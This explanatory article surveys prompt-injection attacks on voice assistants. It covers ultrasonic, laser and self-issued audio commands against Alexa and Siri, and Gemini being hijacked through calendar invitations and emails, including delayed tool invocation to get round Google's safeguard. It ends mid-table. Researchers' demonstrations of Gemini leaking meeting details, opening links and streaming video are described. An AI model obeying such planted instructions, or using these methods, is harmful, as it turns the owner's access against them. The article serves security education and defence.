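# Prompt injection against voice assistants, and the risk to connected photos, bank accounts and other data

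## How a voice assistant works and where an attacker can inject commands

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google's Gemini, is software that answers or acts on spoken requests through a phone, smart speaker or other device. Early assistants mostly set timers and played music. Current ones can also read their owner's mail, manage a calendar, order goods and operate locks or heating, if the owner has given them access to the relevant accounts and devices. The accounts, files and services an assistant can access are its connected data.

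Prompt injection means getting an AI model to follow an attacker's instruction instead of what its user or developer wants. The instruction can reach a voice assistant as sound, or inside text or audio that the assistant processes for its owner. If the attack works, the attacker can use the owner's access without needing a password.

### One request, from microphone to reply

Suppose the owner of an Amazon Echo speaker says, "Alexa, read me my new messages." Until then, the speaker has been listening only for "Alexa," the wake word that activates it. A detector on the device compares incoming sound with the word's acoustic pattern. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the Echo stores and sends no audio until the detector finds a match or someone presses a button. A light then comes on and the device streams the request to Amazon's servers, along with a fraction of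 a second of sound from before the wake word.

The servers check the wake word again with more computing power, and end the stream if they can't confirm it. The first detector makes mistakes. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* says that the name "Alex", or someone saying "Alexa" on television, can wake a device. Neither check establishes who is talking. Speaker recognition, which compares a voice with that of an enrolled person, is a separate function.

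The wake word also protects less of the conversation than it used to, because a setting called Follow Up Mode lets people continue without repeating it. Amazon turns this setting on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa. The company acknowledges that Alexa may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for another request.

Next, the speech has to reach a large language model, which works by predicting text and, in current assistants, interprets requests and chooses actions. Alexa makes a text transcript. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes three ways to build this stage. The first is a chained system, which converts speech to text, runs a language model on the text and turns the answer back into speech. In the second, a single model takes in the audio, decides what to do and speaks the reply. In the third, OpenAI's GPT-Live,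 one model holds the conversation while a separate backend reasons and carries out tasks.

A language model that takes sound directly as input is an audio-language model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that developers moved towards these models because a chain of separate modules is slow and loses acoustic information. Some of these models split sound into tokens, the small units in which a language model handles text. Others convert it into numerical features that the model processes alongside those of the text, and some do both. Moving away from the chain removes a checkpoint, because in a chained system a developer can inspect the transcript before the model acts on it. OpenAI recommends the chained design to developers who want to run such checks.

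The model answers using its context, which contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any content the assistant has fetched. It also has a list of tools, which are functions the assistant can call, such as reading mail or unlocking a door. When the user says "read me my new messages", the model writes a call to the messaging tool. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the messages to the context. The model then writes a reply, which the speaker reads aloud.

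*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's assistants use a central Gemini model, the orchestrator, to plan a task and assign parts of it to specialised agents for Gmail, Calendar, Drive or Google Home. Each agent has its own working context, but its output goes back to the orchestrator. If an agent reads a message written by a stranger, the stranger's words can therefore reach the model that decides what the assistant does next.

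### From fixed commands to models that choose

Older assistants had no such model. Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots* shows how a developer defines an Alexa skill, an add-on for the original assistant. The developer lists intents, which each stand for one action, and writes sample phrases for them. An intent called PlanMyTrip might have the sample "i want to travel from seattle to portland next friday", with the two cities and the date marked as slots to fill. Alexa matches a spoken request to an intent, fills the slots and passes the result to the skill's code. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, describes how developers had to anticipate people's phrasing and users had to remember it.

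This rigidity annoyed users, but it also limited attackers. An attacker who got a command into the microphone could trigger any function on the list, which might include making a purchase or operating a door lock. Researchers did this even with ultrasonic commands that people cannot hear. But the attacker couldn't invent a function or improvise a chain of them. The assistant also only read incoming messages aloud and didn't search them for requests.

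When Amazon launched Alexa+ in February 2025, it described a system that connects language models to tens of thousands of services and devices and lets them make several calls in a row, such as booking a restaurant table and then texting the plan to a friend. If a company offers no programming interface, Alexa+ can use its website as a person would. Amazon also lets outside firms connect tool servers they already run under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

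Voice assistants now read more material as well as carrying out more actions. Customers can send Alexa+ documents, images and emails to summarise, and Amazon lists calendars, emails and linked accounts among the information Alexa uses to fulfil requests. Alexa also reads out phone notifications on some devices and accessories. Much of this material comes from people other than the owner.

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

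Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In both cases, a program mixes trusted and untrusted material. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the underlying problem is that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from.

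*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison with databases is too comforting. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can pass it a value in a way that ensures the engine never runs it. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whether they come from the owner's request or a stranger's email. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. He thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that they should plan for a model that remains "inherently confusable".

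Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, and they intend tool output to inform the model without commanding it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work as intended. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the tag's effect. The researchers then ran the probes on text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag. If the tags had determined how the models represented the text, the probes would have given a probability near 0% that it was user text, but on three of the models the probability was between 79% and 88%.

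Attacks succeeded more often when that confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the system did what the attacker intended) was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. In a separate test of a web-browsing agent, Ye and colleagues found that plain fake commands worked in 0–2% of trials on every model but one, where they worked in 26%. Disguising the commands better raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

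These experiments used text, but the results probably also apply to assistants that work from a transcript, since the model there receives text anyway. Chen and colleagues argue that the boundary between data and instructions is especially blurred in audio-language models, because the same audio can be both material to analyse and a spoken instruction.

Better labelling helps somewhat. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. Filtering for suspicious phrases is not enough either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which works by making a request look reasonable.

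### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the model an instruction personally, while in indirect prompt injection a third party plants it in content that the assistant processes for its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where instructions on a web page could steer the chatbot even when the reader could not see them. Nassi and colleagues distinguish the two types by the user's role, which is attacker in direct injection and victim in indirect injection.

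A jailbreak is a user's attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, usually to obtain harmful content. Chen and colleagues class it as a form of direct injection. Willison treats it as a separate problem because developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection, assuming that the worst outcome is a chatbot embarrassing its maker. His distinction is more useful for voice assistants, because a jailbreaker works against the vendor's rules from their own account, whereas the injections that matter here let an attacker use an assistant against its owner.

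Spoken commands don't always fit the division between direct and indirect injection. If a stranger shouts a command through an open window, it arrives through the user's own channel, as in direct injection, but the owner is the victim. Unlike in indirect injection, the model hasn't mistaken data for an instruction. Instead, the system has failed to establish who gave the instruction. Speaker recognition might stop the stranger, but it wouldn't help if the owner, in her own voice, asked the assistant to read an email containing malicious instructions.

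### Three entrances, and who uses them

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they control and what they want. For voice assistants, it depends heavily on how the command reaches the assistant.

The oldest way to inject a command is to speak or play it within range of the microphone. The attacker may be a visitor, a neighbour, or a broadcaster whose programme plays in many living rooms at once. The attacker must normally supply the wake word or deliver the command while the device is waiting for a follow-up. Acoustic injection is the delivery of a command as sound, or as a signal that the microphone registers as sound.

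Far more people can add to the text that an assistant reads. Anyone who can send the owner an email, share a document or publish a web page can do so from any distance. Nassi and colleagues, who attacked Gemini through calendar invitations, assume only that the attacker knows the victim's email address and can share something with the victim. The attacker needs no expertise in attacking machine-learning systems. The attacker doesn't have to speak the wake word either, because the assistant reads the planted text when the owner asks something routine, such as what meetings are coming up. An attacker can target more people by sending more invitations.

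The third entrance is audio that the assistant analyses, whether a recording the owner uploads, a video's soundtrack, or the live stream of a meeting where the assistant takes notes. The attacker has made or altered the recording, or is taking part in the meeting. Chen and colleagues assume that this attacker can change the audio but cannot see or influence what the user says or types. They also assume that the attacker has access to the model's architecture and parameters, a much stronger requirement than knowing an email address. However, many developers publish their models or closely related ones.

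Attackers' motives vary. The possible attackers listed by Nassi and colleagues include a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is, a burglar who wants a window open, a marketer, a colleague after the victim's data and an obsessive fan who wants live video. To steal data, an attacker has to get the assistant to read it and then send it somewhere the attacker can collect it. Other attackers want to spend the owner's money or leave an instruction behind. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection copied into a model's memory could persist from one session to the next, and Gemini has such a long-term memory, called Saved Info.

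### The same command with different permissions

How much any of these attackers can achieve depends on what the owner has connected. Suppose a single injected command tells the assistant to find the latest email from the owner's bank, forward it to an outside address and buy a gift card, and the model follows it in full every time.

An assistant with no connected accounts has no tool for any of the three steps. The attacker can still influence what it says, and might make it tell the owner to call a fake bank number, but that works only if the owner cooperates.

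If the user also connects a mail account with permission to read and send, the assistant can find the bank's email and forward it, and only the purchase still fails. Willison argues that data theft needs three ingredients: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A mailbox can supply all three, because it holds private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send mail out. An attacker may also be able to get into other accounts, because password-reset links arrive by email.

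If the assistant can make payments, the whole command can go through unless something outside the model stops it. Alexa, for instance, has voice purchasing on by default. Amazon lets owners turn it off or require a spoken code for orders from its store, but it says these settings may not cover purchases through a skill that holds its own payment details. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can do whatever direct access to the same tools would allow.

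## Attacks on earlier assistants: ultrasound, and speakers that command themselves

Several well-known cases of voice assistants acting on the wrong person's words involved no hacking. In January 2017 a television news anchor told viewers about a six-year-old girl who had ordered a $162 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through Alexa. Several Echo speakers picked up his words and began placing orders, as PhoneArena recalled in *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home...*.

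Three months later, Burger King did much the same thing on purpose. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes an advertisement in which an employee says that 15 seconds is too short to explain what goes into a Whopper, then asks, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers within earshot answered by reading from Wikipedia. The agency claimed to have triggered thousands of devices in its entry for the Cannes Lions (2017) advertising awards.

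Google blocked the advertisement the same day. It had apparently registered the sound clip so that its speakers would ignore it, while a person who asked the same question still got an answer, as Android Authority reported in *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017). Another advertiser's recording would have needed a new block. The speakers took their answer from the Whopper's Wikipedia page, which pranksters edited to add "toenails" and "cyanide", according to International Business Times' *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*.

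A more serious accident followed in 2018, when an Echo recorded a couple's conversation at home and sent it to one of the husband's employees, who alerted them (KPBS, 2018). Amazon's explanation, quoted in WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*, involves four mistakes in a row. The Echo woke because a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa". It interpreted the next words as a request to send a message and asked aloud, "To whom?" It then matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked whether that name was right, and took something else the couple said as "right". Amazon called this sequence unlikely and said it was looking for ways to make it even less likely, according to Android Central's *An Amazon Echo sent someone's private conversation to one of their contacts*.

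The Echo asked for confirmation, but it could take any speech in the room as the answer. The couple also used their Echo devices to control heating, lights and security, as DW reported, so a misheard request could have done more than send a message.

### Commands that people cannot hear

People in the room can normally hear a spoken attack. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) made spoken commands inaudible by moving them to ultrasonic frequencies, above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing. The device's microphone and amplifier distort the signal slightly, which puts a copy of the speech back into the audible range. Phones and smart speakers filter out ultrasound before they try to recognise speech, but the filter comes after the amplifier, so it doesn't remove this copy.

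The attacker starts with a carrier, a steady tone too high to hear, and varies its strength in step with the waveform of the spoken command. AM radio carries speech in the same way. If $m(t)$ is the speech and $f_c$ is the carrier's frequency, the attacker plays

$$s_{in}(t) = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t).$$

A perfect microphone would produce an output proportional to this input, with nothing in it that a person could hear. Zhang and colleagues model a real microphone as adding a squared term:

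$$s_{out}(t) = A\,s_{in}(t) + B\,s_{in}^2(t).$$

$A$ and $B$ depend on the hardware. Suppose the carrier is at 25 kHz and the "speech" is a single 1 kHz tone, so $m(t) = \cos(2\pi \cdot 1000t)$. Multiplying two cosines produces cosines at the difference and the sum of their frequencies. The sound in the air therefore consists of tones at 24, 25 and 26 kHz, all inaudible. The linear term, $A\,s_{in}$, only changes their strength.

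The squared term creates new frequencies. Because $\cos^2 x = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2x)$,

$$s_{in}^2(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+m(t))^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1+m(t))^2\cos(2\pi \cdot 50000t).$$

The second part lies between 48 and 52 kHz. The first part no longer contains the carrier at all. Expanding it gives $\tfrac{1}{2} + m + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$, which for the 1 kHz tone is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} + \cos(2\pi \cdot 1000t) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos(2\pi \cdot 2000t).$$

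The microphone's output now contains the original 1 kHz tone, with strength $B$, an overtone at 2 kHz a quarter as strong, and a constant, which carries no sound. When the device filters out everything above 20 kHz, it removes the carrier and keeps the attacker's tone.

The overtone is unwanted distortion that can spoil the attack. On a Nexus 7 tablet, carriers below 23 kHz produced overtones stronger than the tone itself, and speech recognition failed. Real speech also spreads over several kilohertz on either side of the carrier, so a command that takes up 6 kHz needs a carrier above 26 kHz to keep its lower edge inaudible. To check that a whole word would survive, Zhang and colleagues compared a recovered "Hey" with the original on a standard measure of speech distortion. It scored 7.6, against 3.1 for a recording of the word played normally. Recognition systems can usually handle scores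 below 8.

They then tested 16 models of phone, computer, watch, speaker and car, which used seven speech recognition systems between them. The bench equipment included a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. The researchers commanded phones to call a number, a Windows laptop to turn on airplane mode and the Echo to open the back door, and they gave an Audi a command for its navigation system. They counted a trial as a success if the device recognised every word. The Echo result therefore shows that Alexa understood the request, but the test didn't require a door to open.

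Every device recognised its command except the iPhone 6 Plus. The distances varied widely, as this selection shows:

| Device | Speech system | Maximum distance, command | Maximum distance, wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| iPad mini 4 | Siri | 91.6 cm | 50.5 cm |
| Nexus 7 | Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
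| ThinkPad T440p | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | S Voice | 36.1 cm | 56.2 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | built in | 10 cm | not applicable |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | failed | 2 cm |

Only the first three responded from more than a metre away, and those tests took place in an office. An Apple Watch still recognised "Hey Siri" 90% of the time with street noise playing, but "Turn on airplane mode" only 30% of the time. A portable version, made from a Samsung phone and less than three dollars' worth of parts, reached 27 cm, which might be enough for someone standing next to the victim in a queue.

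Unlike the Echo, Siri checked the wake word against its owner's voice, but 35 of 89 synthetic voices passed. Siri did not check the voice that gave the command afterwards.

Song and Mittal achieved a longer range in a separate study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), succeeding in 100% of attempts on an Android phone at three metres and 80% on an Echo at two. Turning up the power doesn't extend the range much further. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues explain in *Light Commands* (2020) that a loudspeaker distorts sound in the same way as a microphone, so at high power the hidden command becomes audible at the source. Another group split the signal across 61 speakers to reduce this leakage, but reached only 7.6 metres in open space. This limited range is the main reason to regard ultrasound as a threat from someone nearby. Researchers have since also tried it on agents built on language models.

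### Fixing the microphone

Zhang and colleagues proposed that manufacturers could build microphones that suppress ultrasound, or add a circuit that detects a modulated ultrasonic signal and subtracts the speech recovered from it. Neither hardware change helps devices already sold, so the team also suggested a software check. Speech recovered from ultrasound differs from ordinary speech between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and a simple classifier trained on ten recordings sorted the other 14 correctly. The test was very small, and all the recordings were of synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri".

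They pointed to the iPhone 6 Plus as proof that a microphone could resist the attack. In 2023 Xia, Chen and Xu explained why it did in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*. The phone has a low-gain amplifier, so its output stays proportional to the incoming sound up to about 115 decibels. On an iPhone X, the distortion that the attack relies on starts at 73 decibels. But low gain also makes a phone worse at picking up its owner's voice, which makes the iPhone 6 Plus a poor model for other phones. Someone speaking softly two metres away could not activate Siri on it, while the iPhone X and XR worked from more than five metres. Xia and colleagues suggest that this is why Apple moved to higher gain, and the later iPhones they attacked were vulnerable. They also found that an attacker can design a signal to get past the earlier software checks.

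### Lasers

Light can carry a command much further than ultrasound. Sugawara and colleagues found that the microphones in phones and speakers produce a signal when a laser hits them, partly because the light creates a current in the microphone's chip and probably also because it makes the diaphragm vibrate. If the beam's brightness follows the waveform of a spoken command, the device registers the command as sound. With five milliwatts, the US limit for consumer laser pointers, they controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor. At 60 milliwatts every device they tested responded, although two Android phones did so only from within five metres. From a bell tower, they also got a command through a closed double-glazed window to a Google Home 75 metres away. They used a laser diode and driver, a telephoto lens, a geared tripod head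 and a telescope. Commands sent this way could open a garage door or unlock a Tesla, often without a PIN. The attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to hit the microphone's opening precisely. Someone at home might notice the spot of light, the device's indicator lamp or its spoken reply. An infrared laser makes the spot invisible, but the researchers tried that only at 30 cm.

### Alexa versus Alexa

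*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) describes an attack that plays commands through the Echo's own loudspeaker, so the attacker needs no laser or separate loudspeaker. If an Echo plays a recording that contains its wake word and a command, its microphone picks up the recording and Alexa carries out the command. Other researchers had already done something similar with Windows computers and Android phones, but they had to get malicious software onto the device first.

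The attack depends on what an Echo does with its own audio when it detects the wake word. If it is playing a radio station or sound from a Bluetooth device, it lowers the volume but keeps playing, so the rest of the command can still reach the microphone. If it is playing an audio clip inside an ordinary skill, it pauses the clip, which cuts off the command. Attackers therefore had to use a radio station or a Bluetooth device.

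To use the radio route, the attacker publishes a skill that plays an internet station and persuades the victim to open it, perhaps by giving it a name that sounds like another skill's. The attacker can then change the broadcast at any time and command many Echos at once from anywhere. Only developers in the US could create this type of skill. To use the Bluetooth route, the attacker must be near the Echo for about 25 seconds to pair a phone with it, which requires no PIN. The phone can then reconnect whenever it is in range, even days later, but it controls only one Echo at a time.

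The lower volume after the wake word made long commands difficult. On a third-generation Echo Dot at half volume, the best synthetic voices could reliably ask for the time, but none managed to dial a full phone number. Faster voices did better because they said more before the volume dropped. Esposito and colleagues then found a second flaw, which stopped the Echo from lowering the volume during Bluetooth playback and doubled the recognition rate on average. The Echo's position also mattered, because nearby objects reflect sound back to the microphone. With the second flaw and several objects close to the Echo, they report a success rate of 99%.

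They also tried complete actions, using the second flaw and their own accounts. They turned off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, changed a linked Google Calendar in eight of nine and called a phone number in 11 of 15. All five attempts to buy something on Amazon worked, although one bought the wrong product. Five purchases are too few for a reliable rate, but it makes sense that purchases would succeed more often than calls, because Alexa can still place an order after mishearing a product name, while one misheard digit ruins a call.

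Alexa asked for confirmation before every call and purchase, and sometimes before operating a light or changing the calendar. The attackers added a "yes" to the recording about six seconds after the command. Alexa asked its question aloud and accepted a spoken answer without checking who gave it. The same weakness allowed the couple's conversation to leak in 2018.

#### What the attackers could learn

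Commands alone gave the attackers some access to personal information. They could add, move or delete calendar events, and make the Echo call the attackers' own phone and then listen to the room. To collect more, they had the Echo open a second skill, Mask Attack, which impersonated Alexa.

A skill normally closes if the user says nothing for eight seconds. Mask Attack stayed open by adding more than an hour of silence to each reply, despite an Amazon rule that limited silences to ten seconds. Anything the user said to the Echo in that time went to the attackers' server, which passed it to the real Alexa and sent back the answer for Mask Attack to read out. The exchange took about five seconds. In household tests, the skill captured all 41 requests. It could also have asked users for a password or PIN, but it could not access a shopping list unless the user had granted permission. The attackers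 learned only what people said or what a fixed command could fetch.

#### Would people notice?

Esposito and colleagues tested the attack in three two-person households. They replaced each household's Echo with their own and described the visit as a usability test. In all three homes they paired a phone with the Echo without anyone noticing, and later sent commands from outside through one or two walls. Everyone in the same room heard the commands, as did everyone in the next room when the door was open. With the door closed, two-thirds heard them, and nobody heard them from a room further away. Commands hidden in songs would have been less conspicuous, but they rarely worked when the Echo itself played them.

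The fake Alexa was harder to recognise. All six people noticed that it was slow and sometimes wrong, but they blamed a bug. One restarted the device because its light was blinking, and the others carried on. The warning lights don't seem to help much. In a survey of 18 Echo owners, only 27% knew that a green light means a call is in progress, and two-thirds never switched off the microphone.

These conditions favored the attacker. Esposito (2023), in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*, acknowledges that the participants already knew the researcher, because it was hard to recruit strangers during the pandemic. People might not leave a stranger alone with their Echo for 25 seconds. An abusive partner, however, may already have access to the room, and the security researcher John Bambenek told Threatpost that people in domestic violence situations were most at risk.

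#### What Amazon fixed

The researchers reported the flaws in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later scored the self-command flaw 9.8 out of 10. Amazon's rating seems closer to the practical risk, since the attacker must either trick the owner into opening a skill or spend time near the Echo.

Between December 2021 and January 2022, Amazon fixed the radio route and the long silences, at least in the form the researchers had demonstrated. Esposito describes the three flaws as partially fixed and lists no repair for the Bluetooth route. In its statement to Threatpost, Amazon mentioned the silences and its monitoring of skills, but not Bluetooth.

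### Inaudible commands from an ordinary speaker

In 2023, Xia and colleagues combined the two ideas in an attack called NUIT, which plays inaudible commands through speakers the victim already owns. Ordinary speakers can't produce sound above about 22 kHz, so NUIT places speech between 16 and 22 kHz, where human hearing is poor, and uses a form of modulation that needs half the bandwidth of DolphinAttack's. The attacker can hide the sound in an app, a website or a video and needs no special equipment. In one version, a device's speaker commands its own assistant. The command has to fit into the time before the assistant mutes or lowers the speaker, which can be as short as 0.77 seconds, but "open the door" is short enough. This worked on three iPhone models, two MacBooks, three Galaxy phones, a Dell laptop and a first-generation Echo Dot. In the other version, one device's speaker commands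 a second device up to 4.6 metres away. That worked on every device they tested except the iPhone 6 Plus.

The victim still has to open the app, page or video, and the attacker needs a suitable voice sample if the assistant checks who says the wake word. When a device commanded itself, Xia and colleagues could silence the assistant's reply only on iPhones. Children may also be able to hear the attack. Zhang and colleagues had avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz for that reason. Xia and colleagues suggest defending against the attack by checking recordings for the near-ultrasonic signal it leaves behind. The check made no errors in simulation, but they could not install it on a commercial assistant to test it.

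## Gemini and the malicious calendar invitation

Nassi and colleagues wrote commands into the titles of calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, then had Google's Gemini read them, whereas attacks using ultrasound, lasers or an Echo's own loudspeaker deliver a command to the microphone. The researchers published their attacks in August 2025, after trying them on the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini.

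WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes a demonstration in a Tel Aviv flat, where asking Gemini to summarise the week's events turned off the lights, raised the shutters on four windows and switched on the boiler. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system with physical effects. The same method also gave them access to emails, meetings, the phone's location and its camera, without any smart-home equipment.

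### From the invitation to the tool call

The attacker first sends the victim an invitation with instructions in its title. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the invitation email. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting and that it lets the attack through. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default. The researchers replied that some of their attacks used an email subject or document title instead. Wen's objection is relevant to calendar invitations from strangers, less relevant to those from a spouse, boss or colleague, who may already count as a known sender, and irrelevant to attacks by email.

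An attacker can make the victim less likely to notice a strange event on the calendar by sending several invitations. Calendar shows only five events at first, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, so a sixth can sit under "Show more", where Gemini still reads it.

Next, the victim asks something like "what are my next events?" Gemini's orchestrator calls the Calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns their titles, including the attacker's, to the orchestrator's context. The attacker's title contains imitations of the markers that separate calendar data from instructions, followed by a false statement that the user has given Gemini a new job. This exploits the same confusion between user text and tool output that Ye and colleagues later measured.

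The last step is a tool call, such as opening a web address or a window in the user's home. In most of the demonstrations, Gemini made this call only after the user replied to its summary with a word like "thanks". Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim only has to do something they would probably have done anyway.

### Why the attack waits for "thanks"

The delay gets around a safeguard that Google already had. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, discovered the weakness in 2023 and explained it in February 2024 in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He found that malicious content could make Gemini call its tools for flights, hotels or YouTube, but not the one that opened the user's mail and documents. The block applied only to the turn of the conversation in which the untrusted content arrived.

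Rehberger therefore wrote an email with an instruction for Gemini to follow when the user next sent a message. Gemini retrieved the email and did nothing unusual. When he sent another message, it searched his Google Drive for a document about cats and copied the text into the chat. This technique, called delayed tool invocation, ties the attacker's instruction to something harmless that the user will say later. Because the latest message is from the user when the tool runs, the action looks like something the user asked for.

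He used it again in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published by Embrace The Red in February 2025. A document about Albert Einstein caused Gemini to end its summary by offering to tell him more. When he answered "yes", Gemini saved to its long-term memory that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low.

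In the earlier post, Rehberger had also considered the damage limited because Google had blocked image links as a way to send stolen data out. He warned of greater damage if someone found another way to get data out or if Gemini gained tools that could change things, and Nassi and colleagues had both.

### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

Nassi and colleagues divide their 14 scenarios into five classes. One class, short-term context poisoning, affects what Gemini says during a single session. They made Google Assistant read out a false diagnosis followed by abuse, and made Gemini recommend a crowdfunding project with a link to its page. They argue that an attacker could just as easily link to a phishing page, but they didn't build one.

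Long-term memory poisoning adds an attacker's content to Saved Info, Gemini's long-term memory. Disinformation is the only scenario in this category, and the evidence for it is Rehberger's demonstration. In tool misuse, the agent that fetched the malicious text also carries out the attack. The researchers asked Gemini to read out the week's events, and the Calendar agent then deleted one at random. They also used this kind of attack to add events.

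In automatic agent invocation, the attack moves from one agent to another, as it does in the window, boiler and light scenarios. Google had tried to prevent this by keeping the agents' contexts separate and letting only the orchestrator start an agent. The attackers got around both rules by making the Calendar agent pass their instruction to the orchestrator in its output. When the user said thanks, the orchestrator itself started the Google Home agent.

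Automatic app invocation lets the attack reach beyond the assistant to other apps on the phone. Gemini's Utilities agent on Android can open web addresses and apps. An app opened this way runs with whatever permissions the owner gave it earlier, so Gemini doesn't need camera access if it can open Zoom, which already has it. The method worked only on Android, through the Gemini app and Google Assistant.

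This class covers six scenarios: downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video, stealing meeting details, stealing email details, and a worm. The worm would collect the victim's contacts and email them the same malicious instructions. Nassi and colleagues reason that it would work because its parts do, but they did not build one. In all, they demonstrated 11 scenarios themselves.

### Meetings, emails, location and live video

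To steal meeting details, the researchers sent two invitations. In the first, they instructed Gemini to add a link to its answer whenever the user asked about the calendar. The link was the attacker's web address with the names of the day's events added to the end. In the second, they instructed Gemini to open that link when the user said thanks. The phone's browser then requested the address, and the attacker's server logged the request, including the event names. The web page could be blank because the request had already delivered the data.

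In the demonstration, the link contained the titles of six meetings, but not their attendees or notes. A title alone can still reveal a medical appointment or a job interview.

To attack email, the researchers needed only one message, with instructions in its subject line. When the user asked about new mail, Gemini listed some recent subjects and built a link containing the subject of an email from a particular sender. Opening the link sent that subject to the attacker. Nassi and colleagues call the scenario exfiltration of a user's emails, but they demonstrated the theft of only one subject line. They did not show an attacker stealing the body of a message or searching a whole mailbox, though a different instruction might extract more.

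Finding the user's location was simpler. The browser opened a page on the researchers' server, which recorded the phone's IP address, the number that identifies its connection to the internet. The researchers used the address to estimate where the phone was. They scored this as revealing a town or neighbourhood, which could show a suspicious spouse that someone isn't where they said they would be, but wouldn't give a stranger an exact address. Opening the page also started downloading a file to the phone.

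In the most intrusive attack, the user thanked Gemini, which then opened a link to a Zoom meeting that the attackers controlled. The phone joined and streamed video of the user. The researchers did this with both an invitation and an email. In WIRED's account of one version, the user triggered the attack by answering "no" when Gemini asked whether it could do anything else.

None of these attacks was certain to work. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the Zoom attack stage by stage, notes that asking Gemini about the calendar doesn't guarantee that the planted instruction will take effect. Nassi and colleagues filmed their demonstrations but reported no success rates, so it is unclear how many invitations an attacker would typically need. They also didn't test whether ordinary users would notice the attack. Gemini sometimes included the malicious text in its answer, where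 an attentive person could have seen it.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk assessment method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored each scenario for likelihood and impact, then looked up the pair of scores in a matrix.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores meaning an easier attack. The video attack shows how this works:

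- Equipment scores 3, because a laptop is enough.
- Expertise scores 2, for someone with the skills of a computing graduate.
- Window of opportunity scores 3, because the attacker can strike at any time.
- Knowledge scores 2, because the attacker must know the victim's email address.
- Preparation time scores 3, for less than a day.
- User interaction scores 2, because the victim only has to do something routine.

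The average is

$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5.$$

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as very likely. The lower bands begin at 1.8 (likely), 1.2 (moderately likely) and 0.6 (unlikely).

Impact is the worst of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. The video attack rates negligible for financial and safety harm, and minor for operational harm because the user can close Zoom. But real-time video of the user is rated a critical loss of privacy, so the overall impact is critical. Taking the worst rating makes sense here because, in an average, the absence of financial loss would offset the harm of a stranger watching through the camera.

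The matrix combines the two scores:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
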